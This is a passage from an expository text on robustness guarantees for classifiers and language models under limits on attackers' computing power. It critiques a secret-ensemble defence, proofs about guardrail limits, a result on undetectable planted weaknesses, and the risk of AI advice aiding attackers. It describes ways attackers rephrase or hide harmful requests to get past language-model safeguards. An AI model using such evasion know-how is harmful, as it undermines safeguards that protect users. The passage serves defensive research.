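The promise for one input now reads: an attacker with this hardware, working for a year, causes an error with probability at most α + 5 × 10⁻¹¹. If an attacker's chance of success grows in proportion to its number of steps, better hardware and faster algorithms change the bound as follows:

| Steps to invert f | Steps per second | Time to invert f once | Bound on the chance of forgery in a year |
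|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹³ years | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 2¹²⁸ | 10²¹ | 10¹⁰ years | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2⁹⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 2,500 years | 0.2 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 18 seconds | none |

Hardware a thousand times faster weakens the guarantee only a little, but an algorithm that cuts the exponent by a quarter ruins it, even though inverting f once would still take 2,500 years. All four rows are consistent with the asymptotic assumption that inverting f takes exponential time.

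The designer can respond with longer strings. Against the algorithm in the third row, 192-bit strings bring the bound below 10⁻¹⁵. This is possible because the secret is artificial and the designer can choose its length, whereas nobody can lengthen whatever serves as the key in a photograph.

### A secret ensemble of classifiers

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) tried to give an ordinary image classifier this kind of guarantee in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*. Their defender uses M binary classifiers. For each one, it secretly assigns every class to one of two groups at random and trains the classifier to tell the groups apart. Each class therefore has a secret codeword of M bits, one per classifier. To label an image, the defender runs all the classifiers and finds the class whose codeword is closest to their outputs. It rejects the image if a fraction r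 or more of the outputs differ from that codeword.

Suppose an attacker wants the ensemble to label a cat as a dog. The two codewords differ in about half of their bits, so the attacker has to flip about half of the classifiers without knowing which. Shi and colleagues assume that every allowed alteration fails to flip at least a fraction δ of the classifiers that separate the two classes. About δ/2 of all the bits then disagree with the dog codeword. If δ/2 exceeds r, the ensemble almost always rejects the image or keeps the right label. The chance of a given wrong label is at most

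exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

With M = 500, δ = 0.3 and r = 0.05, this is about 1 in 22,000. For ten classes, we should multiply by nine, the number of wrong labels, which gives about 1 in 2,400. The published bound omits this factor. With 1,000 classifiers, the chance for ten classes falls to about 2 in 100 million.

The theorem is also stated for attackers who send a batch of queries chosen in advance and see only the resulting labels. Shi and colleagues argue that these labels reveal almost nothing about any single classifier, because removing one would hardly ever change an answer. Their calculation assumes that the outputs are random relative to the codewords, but this is false when a query resembles one of the classes. If each of the 500 classifiers has a 5 percent chance of disagreeing with that class's codeword, a single classifier decides whether the ensemble answers or rejects about 8 percent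 of the time. The proof therefore works only for attackers who make no queries. Even as stated, the theorem excludes attacks in which each query depends on the previous answers, and the direct attacks of this kind that Shi and colleagues cite use at least 10,000 queries.

The assumption about δ also failed in part when Shi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10. It held for most pairs of classes, but on many images, alterations aimed at the class "frog" fooled nearly all the two-way classifiers. They suggest that each network learns a kind of frog detector, whichever classes are grouped with frogs. If an alteration fails on only 5 percent of the relevant classifiers, about 2.5 percent of the bits disagree, and the ensemble accepts the image as a frog.

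Their approach borrows the form of a cryptographic proof, but the assumption is about how neural networks generalise. Cryptographers have never studied it, and a larger secret doesn't repair it. The six parts of a promise make the difference from the other guarantees visible:

| | Smoothing certificate | Signature-based classifier | Secret ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Euclidean ball | up to n/8 bit changes | any fixed set of small changes |
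| Access | complete | complete | none in advance, labels only |
| Queries | unlimited | as many as time allows | none, once we correct the proof |
| Running time | unlimited | too short to forge a signature | unlimited |
| Assumption | none | signatures are secure | every alteration fails on a share δ of classifiers |
| Failure probability | 0.001 per certificate | ordinary error plus chance of forgery | shrinks exponentially with M |

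### Language models without a perturbation set

For a language model, even the first row of that table is hard to fill in. An attacker may rephrase a harmful request, spread it over several messages or hide it in a document. No agreed list defines which prompts count as versions of the same request, and a limit on the number of changed words would miss most of them. We could let the attacker use any prompt up to a given length, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

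Suppose we nevertheless fix a maximum length and a program that decides which outputs are harmful. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) studies whether some defence of limited size can block every harmful output while preserving the required answers to a list of harmless prompts. This problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems about whether some choice works against every possible reply. Most complexity theorists believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, so an efficient verifier would not by itself make the design problem easy.

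A promise about outcomes does not require comparing prompts. One such promise would be that no attacker with 10,000 queries and a stated computing budget has more than a 1 percent chance of getting an answer that a fixed judge marks as harmful. This promise is only as reliable as the judge. It is also difficult to test, because a test includes only some of the attackers the promise covers. If 300 independent attempts by one method all fail, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that this method succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, but we learn nothing about other methods.

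Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that efficient tests cannot always tell a robust model from one with a planted weakness. Ball and colleagues proved in 2025 that filters weaker than the model they guard have limits.

### When advice helps both sides

A limit on attackers' computing power is also hard to maintain if they can ask a powerful AI system for help. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. An attacker and a defender with limited computing power play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and a more powerful AI system gives advice. The attacker can solve every problem the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. Their theorem says that three properties cannot all hold:

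- The advice always lets the defender compute her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker still cannot compute his best strategy.
- Both players receive the same advice, because the AI system cannot tell them apart.

The proof works because one side's best strategy reveals most of the other's. Suppose the defender chooses a row, the attacker chooses a column, and the defender receives the amount shown:

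| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 2 |

The defender's best strategy is to play Top a quarter of the time, which guarantees an average of 1.5. Once the attacker knows that she uses both rows, he only has to make them equally good for her. If he plays Left with probability q, this means 3q = q + 2(1 − q), so q = 1/2. In a large game, the hard part is finding which rows and columns matter. Except in degenerate games, the attacker can learn this from the defender's strategy, and then he only has to solve linear equations.

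The theorem is vacuous unless some polynomial-time problems are harder than linear algebra, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. It also uses a mild notion of harm. A defender who follows the advice in the example receives at least 1.5 on average whatever the attacker does, so she loses only what she might have gained from his mistakes. The danger is greater for defenders who never see the advice or cannot act on it.

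Each of the three properties suggests a remedy. Mattsson and colleagues mention vetting users, asking questions that a genuine defender could answer more easily, and encrypting advice for a known defender. Giving less complete advice could also help. They give an example from a related model, where the players lack information instead of computing power. In that game, publishing everything leaves the defender's average payoff at 1/2, while publishing only selected facts raises it to 3/4. Anyone offering a guarantee against bounded attackers should therefore count the help those attackers can get from public AI systems as part of their resources.

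### An argument from incompleteness

In a June 2026 news release, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publicised a more sweeping claim, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) proves this using Gödel's incompleteness theorem rather than a limit on computing time.

For large n, no reliable checker can verify the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits" for any forbidden prompt x. The statement is nevertheless true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs are n bits or shorter. Suppose a checker could verify it for some x. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts a proof for some prompt, and print that prompt. This program only has to store n and some fixed instructions,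 so for large n it is shorter than n bits, which contradicts the verified statement.

This shows that a checker cannot prove certain facts about how far a prompt can be compressed, but not that the checker fails to block the prompt. A filter that accepts only ten fixed harmless prompts lets no forbidden prompt through, yet the theorem applies to it. Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has another weakness. In one of its two cases, the statement about x is false, and the theorem holds there only because the checker doesn't verify a false statement.

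Even if the conclusion were right, it would mean only that an evading prompt exists. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof gives attackers no method for finding one. NIST's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the proof, is to search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails regularly, and prepare to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford, which is a promise about attackers with bounded budgets.

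### Safety claims that depend on computation

Computer security already relies on guarantees against bounded attackers. These guarantees can cover changes far larger than current certificates allow. Outsiders can test them, because a successful attack within the stated limits refutes them. When a proof shows that a successful attack would require breaking a signature scheme, the developer also benefits from cryptographers' work on that scheme.

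Most classifiers have no proof that attacking them is computationally hard. No known theorem turns an attack on a photograph classifier into a solution to a hard mathematical problem, and for inputs with independent coordinates, efficient attackers do almost as well as unbounded ones. Without a proof, a developer who says that attacks are infeasible is reporting only that known attacks have failed. That can be useful evidence, but it does not justify the confidence people have in encryption.

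Even a real cryptographic assumption can weaken suddenly, as the results of late 2026 on internet cryptography and structured lattices showed. One new algorithm could also break every system that relies on the same assumption. If a failure would be catastrophic, a safety claim should not depend on a single such assumption. A certificate of robustness to small input changes, a limit on queries and a human check on important decisions would still give some protection if a signature scheme failed.

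An attack on a classifier has to succeed while someone still acts on its output, whereas an eavesdropper can store an encrypted message and decrypt it when a better algorithm appears. A developer who follows the research can therefore lengthen keys or withdraw a system when an assumption starts to look weak. This doesn't protect against an attacker who finds the better algorithm first and keeps it secret.
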